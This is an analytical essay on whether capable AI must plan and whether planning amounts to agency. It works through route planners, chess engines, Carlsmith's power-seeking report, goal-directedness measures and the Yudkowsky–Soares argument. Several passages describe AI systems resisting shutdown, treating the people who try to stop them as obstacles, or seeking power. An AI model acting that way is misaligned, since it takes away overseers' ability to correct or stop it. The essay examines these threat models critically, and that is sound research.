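# Planning, consequence modelling and agency: what capability requires and what can be separated

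## Two questions about planning and agency

In artificial intelligence and robotics, planning means choosing actions by comparing the predicted results of sequences of actions before taking any of them. A planner needs enough information to work out what would follow from a given action in a given situation. Researchers usually call this information a world model. "Consequence model" is a plainer name for it.

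Writers on AI disagree about whether a system can do hard things without planning, or without a consequence model. They also disagree about whether a system that has both is already an agent, a word they define in several conflicting ways. Some hold that hard tasks require planning, and that planning with a good model of the world is agency. Others think a planner or a predictor could be extremely capable without pursuing anything.

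Five systems help to pin the disagreement down.

1. A thermostat switches the heating on when the room falls below 19°C and off again at 21°C.
2. A route planner holds a road map and prints directions to any address the user types in. It has no connection to the car.
3. A chess engine picks its own moves and plays them.
4. A language model, which is a neural network trained to continue text, receives a single request for a business plan and returns four pages.
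5. The same language model runs inside a scaffold, meaning software that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools and a memory, and feeds the results back to it. It now opens the accounts, orders the stock, and rewrites the plan when a supplier lets it down.

The thermostat is the easy case because it follows one rule about the present temperature and predicts nothing. The last two are harder than they look because they contain the same neural network, so any difference between them lies outside it.

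### A search by hand

The route planner shows the parts most clearly. Suppose its map has five junctions, A to E, and six two-way roads. A–B takes 2 minutes, A–C takes 5, B–D takes 10, B–E takes 12, C–D takes 4 and D–E takes 3. The car is at A and the user enters E as the destination.

The consequence model consists of those six travel times and the record of which junctions each road joins. It supports predictions such as "take the road to C and you will be there in five minutes". The goal is to reach E. Planning is the search for a route, and Dijkstra's algorithm is a standard way to do it. It keeps the shortest time found so far to each junction. At each step it takes the unprocessed junction with the shortest time, makes that time final, and checks whether going through that junction gives a shorter time to any of its neighbours.

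| Junction fixed | Best time to B | Best time to C | Best time to D | Best time to E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, at 0 minutes | 2 | 5 | none yet | none yet |
| B, at 2 minutes | 2 | 5 | 12, through B | 14, through B |
| C, at 5 minutes | 2 | 5 | 9, through C | 14, through B |
| D, at 9 minutes | 2 | 5 | 9, through C | 12, through D |
| E, at 12 minutes | 2 | 5 | 9, through C | 12, through D |

The search can safely fix the nearest junction because any other route to it would have to pass through a junction at least as far away, and no road takes negative time. Tracing the route back from E gives the plan, which is to drive from A to C to D to E in 12 minutes. The search twice discarded a route that had been the best found so far. All of this happens before the car moves, and somebody else then executes the plan by driving the route.

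The goal is quite easy to separate from the map and the procedure. If the user enters D as the destination, the same map and procedure return the route A–C–D, which takes 9 minutes. Without a destination, the procedure can still list the distance to every junction, but it does not recommend a road.

The horizon is how far ahead results can be and still affect a choice, measured in steps, sub-goals or time. A driver who looks one road ahead and always takes the quickest road not yet driven goes A–B–D–E and needs 15 minutes. This driver is myopic, meaning that only immediate results decide each choice. A driver who considers routes of up to two roads finds A–B–E, which takes 14 minutes. A driver needs a horizon of three roads to find the 12-minute route, because it starts with the slower of the two roads out of A.

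### Signposts instead of a map

A driver without the map could instead follow arrows placed at each junction for traffic to E. The arrow at A points to C, the one at C to D, the one at D to E, and the one at B straight to E. This driver also arrives in 12 minutes, without searching. The arrows are a policy, which is a rule that maps what a system has observed to what it does next, however the system stores it. A policy can be very simple, as a thermostat's is.

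If the road from C to D closes, the driver with the map crosses out one number, searches again and takes A–B–E in 14 minutes, but the driver with the arrows goes to C and finds the road closed. The arrows also don't help anyone who wants the quickest way from B to D. That takes a goal-conditioned policy, which accepts the goal as an input. Here it would be a board at every junction with an arrow for each of the other four destinations, twenty entries in all. There are theorems about how much of the map one could reconstruct from such boards.

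A road authority could have set the arrows by working them out from a map. Or drivers could have tried roads at random, noted when they arrived, and repainted the arrows until the times stopped improving. Engineers call the second method model-free because the system learns its policy directly. They call a system model-based if they built it to choose by consulting an explicit consequence model. Both labels describe how people built the system, and do not settle what a large neural network computes internally after training.

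Chess engines make the difference measurable, because one can switch off the search and see how the engine plays without it. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small network by self-play, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero, which learned chess without human games. The network gives each legal move a probability and estimates who is winning. A tree search then tries out continuations, using the rules of chess as its consequence model. A move that wins a pawn may look best at first, until the search finds a dangerous reply and turns to safer moves.

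Braun rated the finished network on Elo, the usual scale of chess strength, on which a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91 per cent. When the network played its initial choice of move without searching, it rated 1,658. Its rating rose to 2,456 with 100 searches per move, 2,925 with 1,000, and 3,251 with 100,000. Half of the total gain came from the first 100 searches. The ratings come from matches against one opponent, Stockfish 13, at fixed search limits, so they are more useful for comparing the network at different search settings than for comparing it with other players.

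Other networks manage far more without search. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) start from a network that plays at up to human master strength, going from position to move in a single pass. They are wary of stronger labels, with good reason, because an earlier searchless program from Google DeepMind rated 2895 against people playing blitz online but 2299 in a tournament of engines. That program is also not quite a pure example of play without search, because it looks one move ahead and compares the resulting positions, which the network used by Miłosz and colleagues does not do.

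However, the network learned by imitating the output of a tree search. Like the arrows that the road authority set with a map in hand, it relies on planning done in advance. It shows that a system can play strong chess without running an explicit search when it chooses a move, but not that strong chess is possible with no planning anywhere in the system's history. It also leaves open whether the network has learned to look ahead internally.

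Search is still useful at the highest level of computer chess. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes the strongest engines, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, as combining search with a learned evaluation of positions. In April 2026, Stockfish was rated 3652 and Leela Chess Zero 3444 on one standard list, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026).

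### The plan, the planner and whoever acts

"The system plans" can refer to what constructs a plan, the plan itself, or what executes it, and robotics has long had separate words for these. *Planning Algorithms* (LaValle, 2006) calls whatever constructs the plan the planner, which may be a machine or a human. The plan may be a fixed sequence of actions or, when the future state is unpredictable, a policy that specifies an action for each state. A machine usually executes the plan, but a person can too, as in LaValle's example of an algorithm that gives its user an investment strategy.

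In the second case, the search procedure is the planner, the printed sheet is the plan, and the driver executes it. A chess engine does both the planning and the executing. The language model that writes a business plan leaves execution to the reader. Its four pages are a plan, but it may not be possible to tell from them whether the model planned by comparing several strategies or just produced the sort of text that business plans usually contain.

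LaValle also allows a planner to design the whole machine that will act, in which case the machine is the plan. He treats the line between a machine and its environment as arbitrary and drawn differently for different problems. If we draw it around the neural network alone, the fifth case contains a text predictor that receives inputs and returns outputs, just as the fourth does. But if we also include the scaffold of tools, memory and control software, the system acts on the world and responds to what happens.

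The word "agent" can mislead, because *Planning Algorithms* uses it interchangeably with "robot" and "controller" to mean whoever or whatever uses the plan. In the second case that is the driver, so the term implies nothing about what the route planner is like.

Some people who worry about dangerous AI locate the difficulty in choosing plans rather than in carrying them out. In the online dialogue *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, one speaker asks what would happen if a system only listed plans for curing cancer, and answers that "the hard part lives in the choosing of the plans". A commenter replies that the same argument, applied to beating a grandmaster at chess, would lead to a plainly false conclusion. Both sides need the distinction between a plan and its execution to state their disagreement.

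### Three claims that travel together

Arguments about capable AI often move through three claims as if they were one.

1. Capability needs a consequence model. Nothing does well at hard tasks unless it contains information that suffices to predict what its actions would lead to.
2. Capability needs planning. Nothing does well at hard tasks unless it compares the predicted results of sequences of actions.
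3. A system that has a consequence model and plans with it is an agent.

Suppose every strong chess player, human or machine, must have the information needed to predict what moves lead to, but some network can use that information in one pass without comparing lines of play. Then the claim about models is true and the claim about planning is false. Or suppose nothing can find its way across an unfamiliar city without searching a map. Then that capability requires planning, but the route planner, which searches a map, might still not be an agent, depending on how agency is defined. Finally, suppose having a map and searching it is enough for agency. Then the route planner is an agent, but a driver can still get to E by following arrows, so capability on that journey requires neither a model nor planning.

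A system cannot plan without a consequence model, because planning means comparing predicted results. If capability requires planning, it therefore requires a consequence model too. But a system can have a consequence model without planning, and much confusion comes from treating evidence that a system has a model as evidence that it plans.

The first two claims also depend heavily on what counts as a hard task. The arrows to E work perfectly for one destination on roads that never close. Someone who believes that capability needs a model can fairly object that this task is too narrow to count, and ask for many destinations, road closures, or a city nobody has driven in before. The interesting dispute is over how much variety a task needs before a stored policy is no longer enough.

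The third claim depends on how we define an agent. Testing a chess engine with its search switched off can provide evidence about whether strong play needs planning, but it can't settle whether the engine is an agent without that definition. The argument that a highly capable AI system must be an agent because hard tasks demand planning relies on both the second and third claims, so rejecting either is enough to block it. Rejecting them doesn't make capable systems safe, or even passive, since people may build agents simply because agents are useful.

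### Carlsmith's three properties

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report from the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, is a well-known attempt to name the ingredients separately. Its argument concerns systems with three properties.

A system has *advanced capability* if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that, when performed at an advanced level, confer significant power in today's world. Such tasks include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The definition does not specify how the system achieves this performance.

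*Agentic planning* means that a system uses models of the world to form plans that serve its objectives, and then carries out those plans. Carlsmith adds that he does not see this as very different from plain agency. His definition allows any algorithm, as long as the system does something close enough to using a causal model to select actions that score well by its objectives. "Close enough" means that this description justifies the same predictions of its behaviour.

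A system has *strategic awareness* if the models it uses in planning represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over humans and the real-world environment. Roughly, the system could predict about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from switching it off.

These definitions exclude thermostats. AlphaZero counts as an agentic planner, and so would a chess engine built in the same way. But Carlsmith says that AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor at Go, lacks strategic awareness because it models only the board. A chess engine has the same limitation. Generating a business plan does not make a language model an agentic planner unless it generates the plan in order to select outputs that promote its own objectives. Strategic awareness requires a system to use its knowledge in making plans, not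 just to have it.

The route planner is hard to classify. It executes nothing, which counts against calling it an agentic planner, but Carlsmith also allows that a system which can only answer questions may count as an agent, and that a system may plan agentically only once someone has given it a task. It is not clear under the definition whether the route planner is pursuing an objective when it prints the 12-minute route or only serving the driver's. The scaffold fits the definition more easily, because an agentic planner may consist of many interacting parts, none of which is an agentic planner by itself. The same network could therefore fall outside the definition in the fourth case and be part of a system that meets it in the fifth.

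Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning combines a world model, planning, objectives and execution, so it cannot be used to show that a system that models the world and plans will also have objectives and carry out its plans. He also does not define capability in terms of agentic planning. He gives separate reasons for expecting the two to occur together, and he grants that many tasks, such as translation, do not seem to need agentic planning at current levels of performance.

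## What would make a planner an agent

Carlsmith counts a system as an agentic planner only if it carries out its plans. Other definitions of agency drop that condition, or drop planning altogether, so they disagree about whether even a simple system like the route planner is an agent.

Suppose the route planner prints A–C–D–E, but the driver stays at home and nobody adopts the plan. The planner is still an agent under some definitions but not under others.

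### Reasons, commitments and predictions

The standard theory in the philosophy of action defines agency as the capacity for intentional action, meaning action that mental states such as goals can explain. It draws heavily on Donald Davidson, who argued in the 1960s that people act for a reason when a desire and a matching belief cause what they do. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, give the example of someone who turns on a light to get to the fridge because she wants to eat and believes the fridge is in the kitchen.

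To explain the action, the belief and desire must have led her to act as well as fit what she did. Suppose she would also quite like to wake her flatmate and knows that the light would do it. She then has two reasons for turning on the light, but if she acted only because of the hunger, the wish to wake her flatmate doesn't explain what she did.

On Davidson's view, the sheet on the table doesn't make anyone an agent, because nobody has driven anywhere. Producing the plan could still be an action. If the driver had worked out the route with a pencil because she wanted to get to E, that would be as intentional as turning on a light. It is harder to say that the machine acted, because its map might count as a set of beliefs, but the wish to reach E is the driver's. The view also doesn't require an agent to plan, since people turn on lights intentionally without comparing sequences of actions.

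Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) adds intention, which he argues is a state of mind that can't be reduced to belief and desire. An intention settles what to do and shapes later thinking. A driver who has settled on the route A–C–D–E doesn't reconsider it at C unless something relevant has changed. She turns down an errand that would take her through B, and starts thinking about where to buy petrol.

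Bratman distinguishes a plan in the sense of a recipe, which one can know without meaning to follow it, from a plan in the sense of a commitment to act. The sheet on the table is only a recipe, but if the driver decides to follow it, she has a plan in the second sense, even though she compared no routes herself. A chess engine that searches afresh before every move compares many lines of play without committing to any, because it will drop the line it ranked highest a move ago as soon as another scores better. The language model in the scaffold may come closer to having an intention, if it stores a plan and works through it until a supplier fails to deliver.

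Daniel Dennett's view requires much less of a system's internal workings. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) takes him to hold that we are justified in ascribing goals and beliefs to a system when this helps us to predict its behaviour. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. One could predict what the route planner will print by tracing electrical states through its processor, but it is far easier to assume that it wants the quickest way to E and believes what is on its map, and then to work out the route by hand. On Dennett's view, then, the planner is a modest kind of agent even if nobody follows the route, because printing it is already behaviour that we can predict in this way.

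The intentional stance is more useful for some systems than for others. It adds almost nothing for a thermostat, because the rule about 19°C and 21°C already predicts everything the thermostat does. The stance also doesn't require the system to plan. A driverless car that followed painted arrows to E would never search for a route, but we could predict its behaviour from its goal until a road closed.

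### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit meets this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices. The definition excludes things that fit a goal by luck, such as the paper's example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

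Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90 per cent of the time, and a patch of ice makes the mouse slip in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. If the cheese is usually in the left-hand square and the mouse can learn this, it starts going left. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side, a mouse that has learned this heads away from the cheese.

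To turn this into a formal test, researchers change how each part of the situation works and record which changes alter the policy. They then make two checks:

- They cut an outcome off from everything that follows from it. If the policy still responds to changes in how that outcome comes about, the system pursues the outcome for its own sake. The mouse passes this check for cheese but not for its position, since it stops caring about the ice once its position has no bearing on whether it eats.
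- They cut the system's output off from everything it affects. An agent should now stop adapting, because nothing it does makes a difference.

An existing thermostat fails the test because it would still switch the heater on below 19°C if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently for such a heater, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They conclude something similar about most reinforcement learning systems, in which rewards shape a policy through trial and error, because the training process adapts but the finished policy generally doesn't.

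Under this definition, search is important to whether a chess engine counts as an agent. If someone changes how knights move and updates the rules that the search uses, the engine will choose different moves, though its learned evaluation of positions may now be poor. With search switched off, the engine's network will choose the same moves as before.

The route planner is harder to classify, but strictly speaking it fails the second check. When a road closes and someone updates the map, it adapts by printing a new route, but it would do the same if drivers had stopped following its directions and its output had no effect. Its model includes the roads but not its own printouts, whereas a chess engine's model includes its own moves. The route planner and an obedient driver would pass if treated as one system. Kenton and colleagues accept this kind of relativity, because on their account what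 counts as a decision depends on which variables the modeller includes.

A more serious problem is that the test depends on distinguishing changes in how the world works from ordinary observations within it. MacDermott and colleagues object that the definition gives no way to do this. They describe essentially the same mouse in two ways, and the procedure finds an agent under only one description. This makes the test awkward to apply to language models, which receive all new information as text. If the prompt says that banks no longer accept online applications, the business plan will probably change, and one could call that either a new policy or the old policy responding to a new input.

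### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no verdict with a number. They ask how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a goal than by assuming that it acts at random. They represent the goal as a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is, and call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

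$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Here π is the system's actual policy, and U is the utility function. The sum runs over the system's decisions D. Pa_D is what the system observes before a decision, and |dom(D)| is the number of options it has. For each attainable level of expected utility, the set Π_U contains the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. The formula takes the score of the policy in Π_U that best predicts the system's decisions and subtracts the score of a random guess.

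Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. Cheese is worth 1 and no cheese is worth −1. The best model policy also moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's actual move is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. A coin toss scores ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that goes to the cheese only 20 per cent of the time also scores 0.19, because avoiding the cheese that reliably is just as unlikely to be an accident.

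We can score the route planner in the same way. There are four routes from A to E that never visit a junction twice, and one of them is quickest. If the driver always follows the printout and shorter journeys are better, a planner that always prints the quickest route scores ln 4, about 1.39. If the driver never uses the printout, the planner scores 0, because MacDermott and colleagues prove that no system has positive MEG for an outcome it cannot affect. The thermostat doesn't plan, but it gets the maximum of 0.69 for each choice between on and off if it always makes the right choice for keeping the room in range.

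MEG measures only behaviour, so a car that follows arrows and a car that searches a map get the same score if they take the same roads. The score also depends on how hard the task is. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues computed the best policy for crossing a small grid beside a cliff and enlarged the goal from one square to four. The score for that goal fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, and was 18.9 with four. A larger goal lets more policies succeed, so success is weaker evidence that a policy is pursuing it. When they searched over many possible utility functions instead, the score stayed between about 32 and 35, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares and so appeared strongly directed at them.

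The score depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher chooses to measure. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the supposed goal is its own actions, so measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would be uninformative. The score may be misleadingly low if the researcher overlooks the outcome the system pursues. If today's choices affect next week only through tomorrow's state, a system must score at least as high for tomorrow's state as for next week's outcome. This makes signs of a goal easier to find, but it makes it hard to tell how far ahead the goal lies.

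The rock in the pipe is also a problem for MEG. If a modeller treats the rock's size as a choice among ten sizes, only one of which blocks the pipe, the rock scores ln 10. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG covers only the conditions under which they observe a system, and suggest that testing the system under interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from spurious ones. Nate Soares's "wanting in the behaviourist sense" also involves more than one set of conditions, because it means bringing about the same outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles.

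### Ngo's list and the three pillars

In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that the intentional stance works only if we already know which goals to assume, and with a very large neural network we don't. He describes agency by six traits instead:

- *Self-awareness*: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
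- *Planning*: it considers a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones.
- *Consequentialism*: it chooses among those plans by the value of their outcomes.
- *Scale*: its choices are sensitive to effects that are far away or far in the future.
- *Coherence*: the whole system works towards carrying out the plan that it judges best.
- *Flexibility*: it adapts its plans as circumstances change.

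Ngo treats each trait as a matter of degree and offers the list as a starting point, not a complete definition. Kenton and colleagues say that the list describes agency in a much stronger sense than theirs, and that each trait leaves room for interpretation. A chess engine does well on planning, consequentialism and flexibility, but it has no self-awareness, and its choices depend only on what happens on the board. A system that doesn't plan will do badly on most of the list, because Ngo explains every other trait except self-awareness largely in terms of plans.

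In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe three "pillars of agency", each of which comes in degrees. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another when all else is equal. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. A system is agentic if it has all three. They treat planning as a kind of reasoning, and therefore as part of intelligence rather than a separate pillar. They say planning can be implicit, as in a chess network that proposes a move immediately.

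They claim, cautiously, that removing a pillar would prevent most of the ways people could lose control of an AI system. They also make the bolder claim that it eliminates agency altogether, and use this to support their "Scientist AI", a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. The bolder claim follows trivially from their definition if a pillar is completely gone, but it is much less clear that anyone can remove a pillar completely or keep it from returning.

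Bengio and colleagues say that a person with locked-in syndrome has no affordances, but many people with the condition can still move their eyes or blink, which lets them communicate with a willing listener. In the 1990s, Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir by blinking one eyelid. Bengio and colleagues make a similar point when they say that an AI system confined to an isolated computer can still affect the world through its human operators. Even a patient who could do nothing might decide to sell her house as soon as she recovered. Bratman would count that as an intention, so it seems odd to say that she had stopped being an agent.

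Removing intelligence is no easier. Bengio and colleagues still call a system agentic when it is narrow, such as one that drives cars. They think restricting a system's knowledge to one domain could make it safe enough to operate, but not that it removes the risks of agency entirely.

Even if a model lacks the pillar of goal-directedness, someone can add it from outside. Bengio and colleagues say that a language model trained only to match human text has no goals, but that the right scaffold can use it in a goal-directed way. They add that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by the same means. The network would be unchanged, but the whole system would have all three pillars. So the bolder claim holds only for a system with fixed boundaries. Bengio and colleagues propose technical guardrails and legal measures against turning the Scientist AI into an agent.

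### The active-inference criteria

Wilson and colleagues start from two older definitions of agency by Wooldridge and Jennings. The weak definition requires autonomy, communication with people, the ability to perceive and react, and goal-directed initiative. The strong definition adds human-like capacities such as belief, intention, obligation and emotion. Wilson and colleagues complain that AI researchers kept only the weak version, and propose three criteria between the two. These are intentionality (the system's own beliefs and desires must ground its actions), rationality (its decisions must follow from its understanding of the world) and explainability (an observer must be able to trace its actions to those internal states).

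One implementation of the criteria uses active inference, a theory from neurobiology. The system's probabilities for possible states of the world serve as beliefs, and its probabilities for what it would prefer to observe serve as desires. It then selects a sequence of actions by minimising expected free energy, which favours sequences that should lead to the preferred observations or reduce uncertainty. An agent of this kind is a planner that has preferences and acts on them.

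Two of the criteria, rationality and explainability, add less than they seem to. Wilson and colleagues say that rationality is guaranteed given the system's model, and that any odd behaviour comes from mistaken beliefs, unusual preferences or wrong assumptions. If so, no system built this way could fail the test of rationality. Explainability makes agency depend on what observers can work out, so a neural network that nobody understands could become an agent once somebody learned to interpret it. Requiring only that the system's mental states cause its actions would avoid this problem, but that would repeat Davidson's condition.

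They also say that an action on someone else's behalf is not fully autonomous, because it conforms to that person's mental states, and they use "autonomy" and "intentionality" more or less interchangeably. This excludes the route planner, which serves the driver's wish to reach E. But it also counts against an accountant who files a client's tax return, and she is surely an agent.

### The definitions applied to the five cases

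Some of the verdicts below come directly from the sources, such as Kenton and colleagues' verdict on the thermostat. Most come from applying a definition to a case its author didn't discuss, and several depend on facts about language models that can't be learned from the definitions.

| Definition | Thermostat | Route planner | Chess engine | Language model asked for a plan | Language model in a scaffold |
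|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson: belief and desire cause action | No | No, the desire is the driver's | Only if its scores count as desires | Only if it has beliefs and desires | Only if it has beliefs and desires |
| Bratman: commitment to a plan | No | No | No, if it starts afresh each move | No, it only writes a recipe | Perhaps, if it keeps to a stored plan |
| Dennett: goals help to predict it | Barely | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a writer | Yes |
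| Kenton and colleagues: it would adapt | No, but yes with its designers | No, but yes with an obedient driver | Yes with search, no without | Unclear | Unclear, though more likely |
| MacDermott and colleagues: MEG | Up to 0.69 per choice, for temperature | 1.39 for journey time, or 0 if ignored | High for winning, if it plays well | 0 for profit if nobody uses the plan | Depends on its record, for profit |
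| Ngo: six traits | Very low | Low | Middling | Low, unless it plans internally | Possibly high |
| Bengio and colleagues: three pillars | Barely, for lack of intelligence | Barely, for lack of affordances | Yes, within chess | Weakly, since it only writes | Yes |
| Wilson and colleagues: active inference | No, it has no world model | No, it serves the driver's wishes | Yes, if observers can explain its moves | Unclear | Unclear |

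Planning is sufficient for agency on Dennett's view, because anything that searches competently for the best way to reach a goal is predictable from that goal. It is also sufficient on Kenton and colleagues' view, provided that the system's model includes the effects of its own outputs and keeps up with changes in the world. Planning isn't necessary on either view. The car that follows arrows meets Dennett's criterion without planning, and a mouse can meet Kenton and colleagues' criterion by adapting through trial and error.

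Ngo's list, the active-inference criteria and Carlsmith's definition all make planning necessary, or close to it, but not sufficient. Each also requires something else, such as preferences of the system's own or an understanding of its place in the world.

On the remaining four accounts, planning is neither necessary nor sufficient for agency. Davidson's agent can act on a single belief and desire, and Bratman's can adopt a route that someone else worked out. A thermostat can have a high MEG without planning, while a plan that nobody uses has a MEG of zero, however good it is. Bengio and colleagues count planning as part of intelligence, one of their three pillars of agency, but a system can be intelligent without explicit search, and it still needs the other two pillars to be an agent.

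Dennett's definition makes the last step of the argument from hard tasks to agency easy, but the conclusion then also covers route planners, which nobody worries about. Ngo's or Carlsmith's definition makes the conclusion more alarming, but the argument then needs a separate reason to expect that a capable planner would have large-scale goals of its own and act on them.

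## The argument that hard tasks require pursuing a target

One attempt to give such a reason starts from what hard tasks are like. In September 2021, Ngo debated it with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares moderated their two long sessions on a chat server. Soares later gave a shorter version of the argument in a post whose title states its thesis, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023).

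Soares began with two observations about the AI systems of the time. They were poor at long-horizon tasks, such as novel engineering projects on a large scale, and they showed little behaviour that looked like desire. He claimed that these were more or less the same fact. To imagine AI succeeding at such tasks without wanting more things was, he thought, to imagine a contradiction, or at least an extreme surprise. Neither he nor Yudkowsky numbers the steps, but the reasoning comes to this:

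1. Hard outcomes are rare. Of all the sequences of actions open to a system, only a tiny fraction would bring about a difficult outcome.
2. The world upsets fixed plans. Obstacles that nobody foresaw will block most sequences of actions chosen in advance.
3. A system that reliably brings about hard outcomes must therefore keep re-aiming at the same target as obstacles appear.
4. To keep re-aiming at a target in this way is to want it in the behaviourist sense.
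5. So a system that reliably brings about hard outcomes wants something in the behaviourist sense.

The behaviourist sense of "want" ignores what happens inside the system. Soares borrows an example from Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might well start talking about its goals.

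Soares also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that the target need not be the one people trained or asked the system to pursue. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but they came to want good meals, warm nights and friends who admired them. Those wants produced descendants fairly reliably until people invented birth control. The alarming conclusion depends on this second claim and on a further inference, that a system which excels at removing obstacles will treat people who try to shut it down as another obstacle.

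### What rarity shows

Arithmetic supports the claim that hard outcomes are rare. Suppose that opening a shop takes 20 decisions with ten options each, and that a million of the 10^20 possible sequences lead to a profitable shop. Someone who chose at random would succeed about once in a hundred trillion attempts. If someone succeeds regularly, something must have selected their actions.

The system performing the actions may not have selected them, and if it did, it may not have done so by planning. Yudkowsky says this himself, and doubts that a cat catches mice mainly by searching through possible movements on the spot. Evolution built the cat, and each success or failure with a mouse adjusts its brain a little, so its later reactions all tend towards catching the mouse.

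He also asks people to imagine a malfunctioning time machine that emits whatever output will lead to the most paperclips. The machine has no mind, but its outputs could still be deadly if killing people led to more paperclips. He says planning is one way to succeed at search. The first step of the argument is therefore sound, but it lends little support to the claim that capability needs planning.

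### Tasks that the world does not interrupt

The claim about fixed plans fits founding a company much better than proving a theorem, because events such as a supplier's bankruptcy can disrupt a business plan, but no event can make a true lemma false partway through a proof. In the dialogue, Ngo suggested that an AI could become far better than people at proving theorems without having any goals about the world outside mathematics.

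Yudkowsky conceded much of this. He found it plausible that a system could be superhuman at formal proof without being agentic, though he pointed out that human mathematicians pursue goals when they prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones, and he thought a machine would need something like AlphaZero's search to direct its efforts. But he couldn't see how such a system would help. He wanted an AI that could stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, and he knew of no theorem whose proof would do that.

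Science is harder to isolate. An AI that analyses data from a particle collider it neither built nor ran has to model the real world, but it doesn't have to consider its own effects on that world. An AI that designs experiments has to plan, because it must look for a set-up whose results would differ depending on which hypothesis is true. Yudkowsky accepted that analysing the collider data would be meaningfully less dangerous than designing the experiments.

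In this argument, a "hard" task must be both difficult and open to interruption by events in the world. Engineering design fits this definition awkwardly. The designer of a rocket engine has to anticipate many physical problems, but may hand over the finished drawings and leave problems such as late deliveries to someone else.

### Re-aiming and the lookup table

Even when the world can interrupt a task, a system may not have to re-aim, because people can sometimes remove the interruptions. A car factory brings each part to exactly the same spot, so a robot arm can succeed by repeating one movement. But nobody knows how to remove the interruptions that a new business faces.

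A system could also store all its responses in advance, which is the lookup-table objection to the claim that capability needs planning. If a planner can face only a finite number of situations, a table can list what it would do in each. A system that follows the table will behave exactly as the planner does without comparing the results of any actions, so such behaviour does not logically require planning at the moment of acting.

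The usual reply is that the table would be far too big. Suppose the right action depends on 100 yes-or-no variables, such as whether each of 100 suppliers can deliver today. The table then needs 2^100 entries, or about 1.27 × 10^30. A computer that filled in a billion entries a second would take about 40 trillion years to finish. If the right action also depended on yesterday's deliveries, the table would need about 1.6 × 10^60 entries.

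Yudkowsky made a similar point by asking Ngo why a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. Organisations write rules because they don't trust officials to pursue a goal honestly. Yudkowsky argued that a rulebook that worked as well as pursuing the goal would need a physically unmanageable number of rules for what to do in response to each observation. Soares has used the example of sending a biologist, which is much more compact than writing a complete research plan. The plan would need a response to every possible result of every experiment, including new theories to explain results that never occur.

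The size argument rules out literal lookup tables, but not every policy that works without planning. The rule "Order from the cheapest supplier that can deliver" covers all 1.27 × 10^30 states in one line. The chess network that plays at master strength without search also chooses good moves in far more positions than anyone could store. It is an open empirical question how far policies for tasks like running a company can be compressed this way. Proofs show that certain general policies must contain a world model, but containing a model is not the same as planning with it.

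Yudkowsky expects the compression to produce something like a planner. A difficult task contains many smaller problems, and he thinks training will usually find overlapping patterns that solve all of them before it finds a separate solution to each. This is a reasonable guess about training, but the size of the table doesn't prove it. In his notes on the dialogue, Soares admitted that the success of systems built from many shallow patterns had surprised him, though he still predicted they would fall short.

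A lookup table large enough to work around every missed delivery would "want" profit in Soares's sense, because it would make the shop profitable from many starting points and despite many obstacles. The lookup-table objection therefore counts against the claim that capability requires planning, but not against Soares's conclusion.

Some experimental evidence suggests that AI agents that cope better with change also do better on longer tasks. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* compares agents' scores on small generated tests of traits such as persistence and adaptability with their scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. Scores on a simple adaptability test based on developmental psychology had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench scores, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8.

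These results are preliminary. Stronger models tend to do better on most tests, so a high correlation between adaptability and success doesn't show that adaptability causes success. It also doesn't show that an agent that adapts within a task keeps a target after the task ends.

### Where the argument becomes a definition

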